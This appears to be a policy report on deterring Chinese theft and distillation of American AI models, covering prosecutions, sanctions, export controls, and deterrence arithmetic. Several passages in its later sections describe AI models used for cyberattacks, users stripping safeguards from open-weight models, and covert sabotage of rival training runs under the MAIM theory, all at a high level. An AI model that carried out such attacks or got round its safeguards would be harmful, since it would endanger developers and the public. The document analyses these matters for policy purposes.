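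Prosecutors accused Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, of fraud and false statements over ties to a university in Beijing. After the first jury could not agree, a judge acquitted Hu of every charge in September 2021 (LexisNexis, *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted*, 2021). The judge used a court's power to acquit when no reasonable jury could convict, which Judge Chhabria later used in Ding's case.

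In *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (MIT Technology Review, 2021), Guo, Aloe and Hao compiled 77 China Initiative cases and found that nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and about a quarter had been convicted. The conviction rate was low partly because some cases were still in progress and some defendants were in China, so it does not mean that the rest were innocent. Some of the initiative's cases led to convictions for serious theft.

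The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led the department's national security work, said he had seen no sign that bias had motivated the cases. But he accepted that grouping them under one name had created a harmful impression that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

Scientists had already reacted. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the Crossfire*. About 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 per cent had considered leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more. Worried scientists may have been more likely to answer the survey, and considering a move is much easier than making one. But Xie and colleagues also traced scientists through the addresses on their published papers and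 found a steady rise in the number moving from the United States to China. The pandemic and Chinese recruitment probably contributed to the rise.

Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023), in *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?*, found that the initiative also lowered the quality of publications by Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans. A supporter of the initiative might count that as a success, but the departures are probably more important to an AI laboratory that competes for Chinese-born researchers.

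Ding's case also raised suspicions of bias. In April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought it if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. But he let the charges proceed, and later rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent (Eslinger (2026), in *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*). Prosecutors have a practical reason to avoid such suspicions. The colleagues best placed to notice an engineer's undisclosed company in China are often Chinese, and they are less likely to go to the FBI if they expect it to investigate them too.

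## Sanctions and blacklists against those who profit from stolen AI

The American government can sanction a company without a trial, including one that will never face an American court. Sanctions can target both the thief and the businesses that gain from the theft. In 2026 American officials repeatedly threatened to sanction Chinese laboratories for copying American models, but the sanctions they did impose over stolen AI technology targeted Linwei Ding's failed start-up and its alleged investors.

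### From a public accusation to frozen assets

The mildest penalty is a public accusation. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). An accusation hurts a company only if it drives away customers, partners or investors, and this one seems to have driven away few. Seven weeks later, AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) described Kimi K3 as gaining ground in the United States and elsewhere.

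The Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list, goes a little further because it restricts what the Defense Department can buy. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are on it, yet OpenAI and Google reportedly supplied AI services to their Singapore subsidiaries, which was legal, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026). Companies can also fight the listing in court, and in October a federal judge blocked some of the Pentagon's restrictions on Alibaba, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*.

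The Entity List is more severe. American companies need a licence to ship goods, software or technology to a listed company, and the Commerce Department usually refuses one. Listing hurts laboratories that buy American chips and the American firms that sell to them. But a listed laboratory can rent chips in an overseas data centre, buy through an intermediary, or carry its training data abroad on disks. Kharon, a risk intelligence company cited by Just Security, found that listed Chinese technology companies had created new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. The Commerce Department wrote a rule that automatically extends the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but suspended it until November 2026 as part of the trade truce with China.

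Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025, when the Commerce Department cited its contribution to China's military modernisation. American agencies nevertheless accuse it of copying American models well into 2026. Zhipu was not listed for copying, so its case is a poor test of whether the threat of listing would deter copying. But it suggests that being listed does not stop a company from copying.

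Investment limits restrict a company's access to American money. The Treasury can bar Americans from trading the securities of companies it links to China's defence or surveillance industries. Separate rules restrict American investment in sensitive technologies abroad. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed extending those rules to North Korea and several other countries, according to The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026). These limits matter most to companies that hope to raise money abroad and much less to those with state funding. Investors can also route money through third countries. The Atlantic Council found that cross-border investment had made the owners of spyware companies hard to trace.

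Blocking sanctions are the most severe. They freeze a company's assets under US jurisdiction and bar Americans from dealing with it, which also cuts it off from most payments in dollars. The Treasury automatically extends them to any company that blocked parties own at least half of, including new subsidiaries, though the owners could avoid this by selling enough shares to bring their stake below half. Blocking also does the most damage to outsiders, because the company's American customers and suppliers have to stop doing business with it.

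### A plan to escalate in three phases

Just Security's March 2026 plan would use these tools one after another. In the first phase, the Commerce Department would add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List and refuse licences by default. For those three companies, this would reverse the administration's January loosening of chip export rules. The plan exempts talks about AI safety so that useful technical contact could continue.

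In the second phase, the president would use the 1977 International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to declare a national emergency over the theft of American AI capabilities and issue an order that stops American cloud companies from selling computing power for training to the listed laboratories. The order could also freeze the assets of executives and engineers who took part in the copying, and of the resellers that ran the false accounts. The government would add the investment limits and the Pentagon's list at this stage, partly because both make it harder for a laboratory to present itself as a purely commercial business.

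President Obama's 2015 order on hacking might already cover this conduct. Just Security prefers a new order because the old one allows only full blocking sanctions, and because an order written for AI theft would send a clearer message.

The third phase would block the laboratories' own assets if they had not changed their conduct. The government could then sanction foreign cloud companies, overseas data centre operators and chip smugglers that helped them. These businesses would have to choose between their Chinese customers and access to the American financial system.

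The gradual approach keeps the threat credible by leaving the laboratories something to lose at each stage, and it makes clear what would end the pressure. But it also gives them time to adapt. Moonshot has been releasing a major model about every six months, so it could finish several while officials gathered evidence for each phase. A reseller can disappear and reopen under another name even faster. The plan would probably work better if the government prepared all three phases in advance and moved to the next on a fixed date.

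### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

In April 2026, Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would turn part of this plan into a regular procedure. The executive branch would have 180 days to identify which foreign entities had copied closed American models and who had supplied their false accounts. It would also have to record any help from foreign governments and assess how much the copying had contributed to each laboratory's work. Outsiders still cannot measure that contribution.

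The bill would put those responsible on a public list of "AI Model Extraction Attackers". Officials would report to Congress 30 days after the assessment and update the report every year for three years. A government committee would then vote on whether to add each company, and certain majority-owned affiliates, to the Entity List. The president could also choose to block their assets under IEEPA. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that copying lets China get around the chip controls, because its laboratories can draw on American models instead of training their own.

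Just Security defends leaving the decision to the president, because being able to postpone sanctions or attach conditions to them gives a president bargaining power that automatic sanctions would not. But this discretion also lets a president do nothing. The public list would at least let Congress see which companies the government had named but not sanctioned.

Critics object that the government could put a company on the list without publishing much evidence. The Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) describes a proposal to require a public summary of the evidence for every accusation, so that the list does not simply repeat what American AI companies disclose. Some experts also want explicit protection for open-source development and safety research. Both changes seem sensible. Beijing would benefit if a company could show it had been listed by mistake, and the evidence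 summary would also help persuade allies.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill without objection on 22 April. In June, Huizenga proposed attaching it to the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress has passed every year for decades (US House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). It was still not law in mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged Congress to pass it. In early December, negotiators agreed to include three China measures in the final defence package, all on chips or chipmaking equipment (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The model-theft bill was not among them. Unless Congress passes it in some other form before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

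### The listings held back in June 2026

The administration already had the power to list Chinese laboratories but had decided not to use it. An interagency committee decides who goes on the Entity List, and the Commerce Department publishes the additions. According to Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, published in June 2026, the committee had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies the previous year. The department had not published any of these listings, so none had taken effect.

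Sources told Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, had avoided adding Chinese companies to the Entity List since late 2025 for fear of escalating tensions with Beijing. The department had added no one to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. It did not directly explain the gap, but said it used the list and other tools every day. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that trade policy was "overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool".

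The committee approved blacklisting DeepSeek before Anthropic published its evidence of copying in February 2026, so copying was probably not the main reason. In 2025 a State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence services, and of trying to obtain restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Still, a laboratory copying American models could learn from Reuters' report that the government had decided to act against DeepSeek, then held back to protect a trade deal.

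Developers can often trace distillation to a company, so the chance of punishment depends mostly on whether the government chooses to act. If a laboratory lowered its estimate of that chance from one in two to one in ten after reading the Reuters report, the penalty needed to deter it would be five times as large, by the earlier inequality.

Holding sanctions in reserve as a bargaining tool can be more useful than imposing them, but it discourages theft only if the concession won in return concerns theft. In 2015 Washington used the threat of sanctions to win Xi's pledge on commercial hacking. In 2026 it seems to have withheld the listings in return for calm in the trade dispute, and there was no public sign that DeepSeek had to change anything to stay off the list.

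In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent tried to restore the threat, writing on X that if Chinese copying crossed the line into theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", according to Hindustan Times' *Is China Stealing American AI?*. CNN quoted the warning again in September, when American agencies accused six Chinese companies, but the agencies did not propose specific sanctions. The same day, Bessent told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". This made the copying sound harmless, which was at odds with threatening sanctions. Xi visited Washington later that month, and the two governments extended the trade truce to January 2027.

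On 23 November, the Commerce Department made its first new listings since October 2025, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*. It listed seven companies in Southeast Asia, including Megaspeed, a cloud company that American authorities suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. Bloomberg's *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions* reports that the department cited a risk that the companies would divert restricted chips, and that Alibaba said Apex had never done so.

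The listings show that the truce did not rule out all action against Chinese companies. But they came during a scandal over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed, while Congress was investigating the department's delay. None of the six laboratories accused in September was on the new list.

### The October sanctions over Google's secrets

The government had meanwhile begun to use PAIPA, the 2022 law on trade secret theft, after leaving it unused for about three years. Peter Williams, an Australian who worked for an American defence contractor, stole eight of his employer's *zero-day exploits*, techniques for attacking software through flaws that nobody has yet fixed. On 24 February 2026 the State Department sanctioned Operation Zero, a Russian broker of such tools whose customers include the Russian government, according to the department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates*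 (2026). It also sanctioned the broker's owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, and an affiliated company in the United Arab Emirates, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). These first targets had no connection to AI or China.

The second use, on 19 October, was the first against Chinese companies. The State Department sanctioned Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan; the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus; and three partnerships linked to MiraclePlus, two of them investment funds. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for shares, according to AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding was acquitted of economic espionage in August, a verdict prosecutors are appealing, but the department could still impose the sanctions because PAIPA doesn't require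 a link to a foreign government.

OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions, set out the penalties in its notice *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026). They block the partnerships' property, ban almost all transactions with them except imports of goods, bar Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or debt, and stop their payments through the American banking system. OFAC also issued a licence that gave companies time to wind down existing business.

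The sanctions came too late to hurt Zhisuan, which was already defunct, according to Ding's lawyers. MiraclePlus has much more to lose. It grew out of the Chinese branch of the Silicon Valley start-up programme Y Combinator and has backed several prominent companies, two of which are considering listing their shares in Hong Kong, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. If a fund can lose access to dollars over a small investment, other investors have reason to ask founders where their technology came from. That could make it harder for an engineer in Ding's position to raise money.

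This effect depends on investors believing they can avoid punishment by being careful. MiraclePlus denied that it ever invested in Zhisuan and said the sanctions came without prior contact. The State Department may well have evidence to the contrary, but no court has examined MiraclePlus's role. If investors conclude that merely considering an application from the wrong founder can get them sanctioned, they may give up on American money altogether instead of checking founders more carefully. The department could reduce this risk by publishing what MiraclePlus knew and what it would have to do to come off the list.

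### China's threat to retaliate in kind

Beijing objected the next day and promised unspecified "necessary measures". On 26 October, a week after the sanctions, China's Ministry of Commerce published draft rules that would let it punish foreign companies for stealing Chinese trade secrets. According to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026), a newsletter from an American law firm, the ministry could bar an offending company from trading with China or making new investments there, and keep its staff out of the country. It could lift the penalties if the company stopped and paid compensation. Chinese firms with a genuine need to do business with a punished company could apply for an exemption.

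The draft, like PAIPA, treats trade secret theft as a matter of national security. It goes further by letting the ministry act against a "real threat" to China's interests before any harm has occurred. Public comment closed on 24 November. China may have been planning such rules anyway, since it had tightened several other controls on technology leaving the country during 2026, but the timing looks like a warning.

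A trade ban under the rules would probably hurt American companies with factories, suppliers or customers in China more than American AI laboratories, which sell little there. Anthropic, for example, restricts access in China. The companies hurt by the ban would then have reason to lobby Washington against sanctions for AI theft. A ban on entering China could affect laboratories more directly, through American employees who have family there.

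The rules also give Beijing a milder way to respond than restricting rare earths, which could help keep a dispute over one company from growing into a trade war. But if each government can punish theft under its own rules and standard of evidence, each is likely to dismiss the other's findings.

### Punishing theft and denying inputs

Much of what the United States did in autumn 2026 made life harder for Chinese AI companies without punishing them for theft.

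| Date (2026) | Measure | Who it targets | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | First PAIPA sanctions | Operation Zero, its owner and an affiliate | Stolen trade secrets |
| 19 October | Second PAIPA sanctions | Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three linked partnerships | Stolen trade secrets |
| 20 October | Removal from federal civilian systems | DeepSeek | Risk to government data |
| 19 November | Licences for large-scale overseas computing | Companies based in China and other restricted countries | Access to advanced chips |
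| 23 November | Entity List additions | Megaspeed, Apex and five others | Risk of chip diversion |

The Department of Homeland Security issued the DeepSeek order because it feared that government employees' prompts could reach servers in China, where the state can demand access. The order covers tools built on DeepSeek's published code and requires federal contractors to keep DeepSeek out of their systems. According to Steptoe, it may discourage Western companies more widely from using DeepSeek. DeepSeek could lose business as a result, but it could not win that business back by giving up distillation, because the order does not depend on how DeepSeek trained its models.

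The November rule on overseas computing closes a gap in the Entity List. Data centres outside the United States now need a licence to provide Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Operators that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one, and VOA reports that the Commerce Department will consider applications case by case. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies.

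This appears to be hurting Moonshot, which rents its computing power and favours overseas providers. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that losing those providers entirely could stretch the gap between its major models from six months to a year or more. The Business Times carried the story as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, which reports that Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until the middle of 2027. Moonshot has looked for computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors.

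American developers' account controls also slowed Chinese work, according to the same report. One source said that better safeguards against copying had partly caused the delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5. The computing rule had been in force for only a week when Reuters published, so it can hardly explain the delay.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation delays updates to existing models, which rely on examples from stronger ones, while the computing rule affects the long initial training of new flagship models. He expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term. Over time, though, the switch to Chinese chips could leave China's AI industry less exposed to American restrictions.

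Moonshot's reported response to the account controls is the best available evidence on whether a laboratory changed its conduct. One of Reuters' sources said Moonshot switched to copying Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to copy. Google and Meta did not immediately comment. If the source is right, hardening protected two developers but shifted the copying to two others, and Moonshot was as willing to copy as before. Developers could limit this by warning one another about suspicious accounts, as the agencies urged in September. Just Security notes that companies had shared little information about distillation by April because they were unsure whether antitrust law allowed it, and calls for government guidance confirming that it does.

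The computing rule may even weaken later threats of punishment because, like the general chip controls, it applies to Chinese companies whether or not they copy American models. Just Security's second phase would have restricted computing power only for the laboratories responsible for the copying, and the government could have offered to restore it. In January the administration had allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, which might have given Chinese companies something else to lose, but by late 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling it to them.

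### Objections to sanctions over copying

Some lawyers doubt that distillation is theft. They think a model's answers are unlikely to count as intellectual property the way a book does. Even if they did, the copier learns from them rather than reproducing them, much as a writer learns from reading. American companies could sue for breach of their terms of service, but they would struggle to collect evidence from overseas middlemen, and the case would move much more slowly than the technology.

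This is a serious objection to using PAIPA, which requires a trade secret. Just Security concedes the point and would rely on the Entity List and IEEPA, neither of which requires one. There is some precedent for punishing theft through the Entity List. The Commerce Department earlier listed 19 Chinese entities for reasons that included more than a dozen thefts of American trade secrets, according to the US State Department's *U.S. Imposes New Sanctions on People's Republic of China Actors*. Bessent was less careful when he threatened sanctions for copying that crosses the line into "IP theft", because he tied the threat to the question that lawyers dispute. He could have named conduct that is easier to prove, such as running thousands of false accounts.

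Another objection is that American developers are in no position to complain. They trained their own models on material scraped from the internet, often in possible breach of websites' terms, and still face copyright lawsuits over it. After Anthropic's report in February, Elon Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". China's commerce ministry has also accused the United States of double standards.

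Just Security responds to the charge of hypocrisy by arguing that the Chinese laboratories used false accounts to get around access controls. It adds that authors can sue American companies in American courts, while American companies have little hope of holding a Chinese laboratory to account. Its main argument is that the government has its own interest in keeping advanced capabilities away from China's military, however American developers behaved. That argument answers the charge, but it also makes a promise to lift the sanctions harder to believe, since Beijing already says that Washington wants to monopolize the industry.

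Sanctions would also hurt American companies that have built products on the accused laboratories' open-weight models. Blocking sanctions could interrupt payments, hosting and licences, and Just Security acknowledges that they would raise hard questions even about models released under permissive licences. A company that has already downloaded the weights might not know whether it could keep using them or accept updates. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies warned in an open letter against "sweeping restrictions" and asked for narrower legal and commercial remedies.

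The government could soften the effect with wind-down periods and general licences, as it did in October for the companies linked to Ding. It could also start with the Entity List, which Just Security expects to cause only limited disruption because it restricts what Americans supply to a laboratory, not what they download from it. A licence that let Americans keep using the models would spare them most of the disruption, but it would also remove some of the penalty on the laboratory, because open-weight developers want their models to be widely used abroad.

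## Why theft of AI may be harder to deter than earlier espionage

Governments have mostly punished the theft of things with limited value, such as a method for making pigment or a design for an engine blade. Advanced AI may be worth far more, at least to leaders who expect it to decide which country is strongest. It also goes out of date faster than a court can act, and nobody can take back a stolen copy. AI is also making hacking easier, and the governments that want to keep foreign spies out of their own laboratories also want to spy on foreign ones. Each of these differences weakens the threat of punishment, though usually less than it first appears to.

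### A prize that no penalty can match

In the earlier example, a stolen model was worth $1,000 million to the thief's government. Suppose instead that its leaders expect advanced AI to shift the balance of power, and value the theft at $100 billion. The laboratory is well defended, so the theft has a one-in-ten chance of success. The chance of punishment is also one in ten, and the attempt costs almost nothing compared with the prize. The penalty, S, must then satisfy

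S > (0.1 × $100 billion) / 0.1 = $100 billion

The two chances are equal and cancel out, so the penalty has to exceed the full value of the prize. Even if the attempt cost $1 billion, the most RAND allowed for a top-priority operation by a leading state, the required penalty would only fall to $90 billion. A government is unlikely to impose a loss that large over one theft, because doing so would cause enormous damage to its own economy.

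Better detection and security still reduce the penalty needed for deterrence. Tripling the chance of punishment cuts it to about $33 billion, and reducing the chance of success to one in a hundred cuts it to $10 billion. Doing both cuts it to about $3.3 billion, less than the original example required for a far smaller prize behind weak security. Penalties can only be so large in practice, so the more a sponsor values the prize, the more deterrence depends on hardening.

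Some writers do describe a prize on this scale. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects essays on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or outdo people at most kinds of mental work. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the volume. In it, Karl Mueller of RAND lists what enthusiasts expect AGI to give a country: weapons that others cannot defend against, protection from nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating other countries' politics.

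The argument that a short lead could become permanent depends on AI taking over AI research. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, call this an "intelligence recursion". They think it could take one country to superintelligence while its rivals were still months behind. They point out that leading AI companies are planning for something similar, and that governments cannot base their security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

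Other scholars think the prize is smaller. In the same volume, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country safely invade a rival that has nuclear weapons, which limits how much it could extort from that rival. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach each milestone too close together for any of them to exploit a lead. In his RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr predicts thousands of small steps that arrive at different times in different fields. If Mazarr is right, a single theft captures one of them, and the gain is closer to the $1,000 million in the original example.

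A thief also needs chips to profit from a stolen model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, takes up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report. It is far too large for a home computer, but a company or ministry could easily run a few copies. Transforming an economy or an army with it would take vastly more chips. The Business Times reported that, according to a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, the computing capacity available in China could not replace what the company rents abroad. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), called 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

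An intelligence service could use a stolen AI model to search for security flaws with only a modest number of chips, and would not need to believe in superintelligence to want one. Lohn testified that China had little motive to steal AI until recently, but that leading models now offer a tactical advantage, especially in hacking. Anthropic did not let the public try its Mythos model, so China might have to steal it to learn what it could do. AI companies also hold information on thousands of newly discovered security flaws, which would be valuable to any intelligence service.

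Deterrence depends on how much the sponsor believes the stolen AI is worth. Mazarr finds that most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI could do for its military, but notes that American companies and investors have strong reasons to do so. Their claims may attract capital at home and also persuade a foreign government that theft is worth almost any penalty.

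### Punishment in years, leads in months

The advantage a thief gains from stolen AI may last only months, but prosecution can take years. More than two and a half years passed between the FBI's search of Linwei Ding's home and his sentence, and the Pangang prosecution ran for 14 years without a verdict. Sanctions can be faster, but by the start of December 2026 the United States had not imposed any on a Chinese laboratory for distillation.

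One way to estimate that advantage is to measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, since a thief gains little by stealing capabilities that are already freely available. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights a month before, and it will keep growing until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

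Studies of how far open-weight models trail the frontier use different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings from an American research group, covers both general ability and hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute measured only hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and found that the gap was between six and ten months through most of 2025 and has since narrowed. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports on American government evaluators' tests of a single Chinese model. An independent analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, separates tests with public questions from tests with private ones.

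| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of the best open-weight model | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, on average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Digital Watch, 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
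| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The gap is probably longer on private tests because developers can tune their models, deliberately or not, to questions like those already published. All the estimates compare open models with closed ones that customers can already use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so stealing an unreleased model would put a thief further ahead. The gap may also be widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that limits on computing power and distillation could stretch it to about nine months, which would make a stolen American model more valuable.

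Delay by itself weakens a penalty only moderately. If a sponsor treats a loss next year as 80 per cent as bad as the same loss today, a penalty three years away counts for about 51 per cent as much as an immediate one (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512), so the government has to roughly double it to compensate. A more serious problem is that by the time the penalty arrives, the officials who ordered the theft may have left their posts, and the company they stole for may already have used the model to win customers or build its successor.

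Sponsors do, however, expect to deal with the same government again. Moonshot releases a major model about every six months, so a penalty that comes too late to affect the stolen model can still affect the next one. Losing all its overseas computing could delay each Moonshot flagship by six months or more, which would wipe out the lead a company gains by stealing a model three to six months ahead of the free ones. A government that can impose such a delay soon after a theft does not need to win a court case.

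That reply depends on the sponsor caring about the next round. In bin Oslan and Johnson's model of tolerated spying, officers hold back only when many rounds of limited spying are worth more than one all-out theft. A government that expects an intelligence recursion might think the winner of this round will never have to play another. Repeated dealings therefore do little to restrain a sponsor that believes the race is almost over, though they restrain one that wants to compete in the AI market for years.

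### Copies that nobody can take back

Economic sanctions usually come with an offer to lift them if the target stops what it was doing. A thief can stop using a stolen model, but cannot prove that it has deleted every copy. If the thief publishes the weights, people around the world can download them within hours, and sanctioning the publisher will not remove those copies. Users can also remove a published model's safeguards, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out.

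Several Chinese laboratories routinely publish their models' weights. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026 and released its weights less than two weeks later, as promised. A company that had secretly built a model on stolen weights might well do the same, because it attracts users through free distribution. In doing so, it could release dangerous abilities without meaning to harm anyone.

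Still, stealing a model and publishing it are separate decisions, and a government can threaten to punish each one. It could reserve its heaviest penalty for publication, so that a thief who already has a copy still has something to lose. This works only if the government has not already imposed every penalty it can for the theft. It would also have to trace the published model to the stolen one, which is difficult if the thief has trained it further.

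A state also has its own reasons not to publish a stolen model. Publication would give the model to all the state's rivals, removing the advantage of having stolen it, and would give the original developer a copy to examine for signs of theft. Extortionists have less reason to hold back, since they make money by threatening to publish. A criminal group that leaked a model after failing to collect a ransom might have few assets to freeze.

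The harm from a leak also shrinks over time. By the estimates above, free models reach the abilities of today's best public ones within three to ten months, so a leak gives people abilities they would probably have had soon anyway. For ordinary skills such as writing or translation, this mainly affects the developer's revenue. For hacking, software companies can use those months to find and fix flaws with the stronger model before attackers have anything like it. A leak would take that time away, and punishing the spy later would not restore it.

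### Cheaper attacks from more directions

Hacking used to require scarce experts, which kept the number of capable attackers small, but AI is reducing the need for them. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed a hacking operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, that used an AI model for much of the work. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that an open-weight Chinese model, GLM 5.3, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

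British and American government evaluators also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before the company published the model's weights. They concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that they also found it significantly weaker than the leading closed models. The result suggests that amateurs could break into a small supplier, but not that they can now steal weights from a frontier laboratory, which is far better defended.

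Under the inequality, cheaper attempts require a larger penalty to deter theft. In the earlier strong-security example, one attempt cost $50 million, had a one-in-ten chance of success and required a penalty above $500 million. Suppose AI agents cut the cost to $5 million, so the same budget pays for ten attempts. If each has an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent. If the overall chance of punishment stays at one in ten, the required penalty rises to about $6,000 million.

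Repeated attempts also give investigators more evidence. If every attempt carried a one-in-ten risk of punishment, the overall risk would also reach 65 per cent, and the required penalty would be only about $920 million. Real attempts are not independent, because a defence that stops one will probably stop similar ones, and a failed break-in alerts the laboratory. In this calculation, the required penalty falls from $6,000 million to $920 million only if investigators can link the attempts to a sponsor.

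AI may make cyberattacks harder to attribute. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, warn in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that it could make sophisticated attacks very difficult to trace, or flood investigators with false evidence about who was responsible. Investigators have often reasoned that only a state could have mounted a particularly skilled operation, and this inference weakens as more groups acquire the same skills. In Baliga and colleagues' model, each suspect is safer from retaliation when there are more plausible suspects. Anthropic could watch what the hackers of 2025 did because they were using its service, but an attacker who runs a downloaded model on its own computers leaves no record with an American developer.

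Defenders have the same tools, and usually better ones. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, so a frontier laboratory can search its own systems with a stronger model than most attackers have. It can also use AI agents to read access logs too large for any human team to read. These advantages help only if the laboratory acts on them quickly. The Firefox result shows how an attacker can exploit the days between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' computers.

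### Governments that want to see inside

The United States and China each want to know how close the other's laboratories are to a breakthrough. Vaynman and Volpe explain that the two countries cannot easily settle this by agreement because the same AI serves civilian and military purposes, so checking compliance with any limit would require inspections that exposed commercial and military secrets. Without inspections, each government has to rely on spying to learn about the other's progress.

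One theory treats that spying as a source of stability. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Under this theory, if a country seemed close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, they would see a threat to their own survival and sabotage the project. They might covertly corrupt its training runs or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centres. Since every country would know this, none would make an open bid for dominance.

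As Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge, MAIM only partly resembles nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a country disables the dangerous project before it succeeds. In the terms used earlier, this is closer to denial than to punishment, because the project fails, so it matters little whether the victim can identify the saboteur. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as the main red line. They want governments to discuss and refine such lines, escalate in steps and eventually verify each other's conduct.

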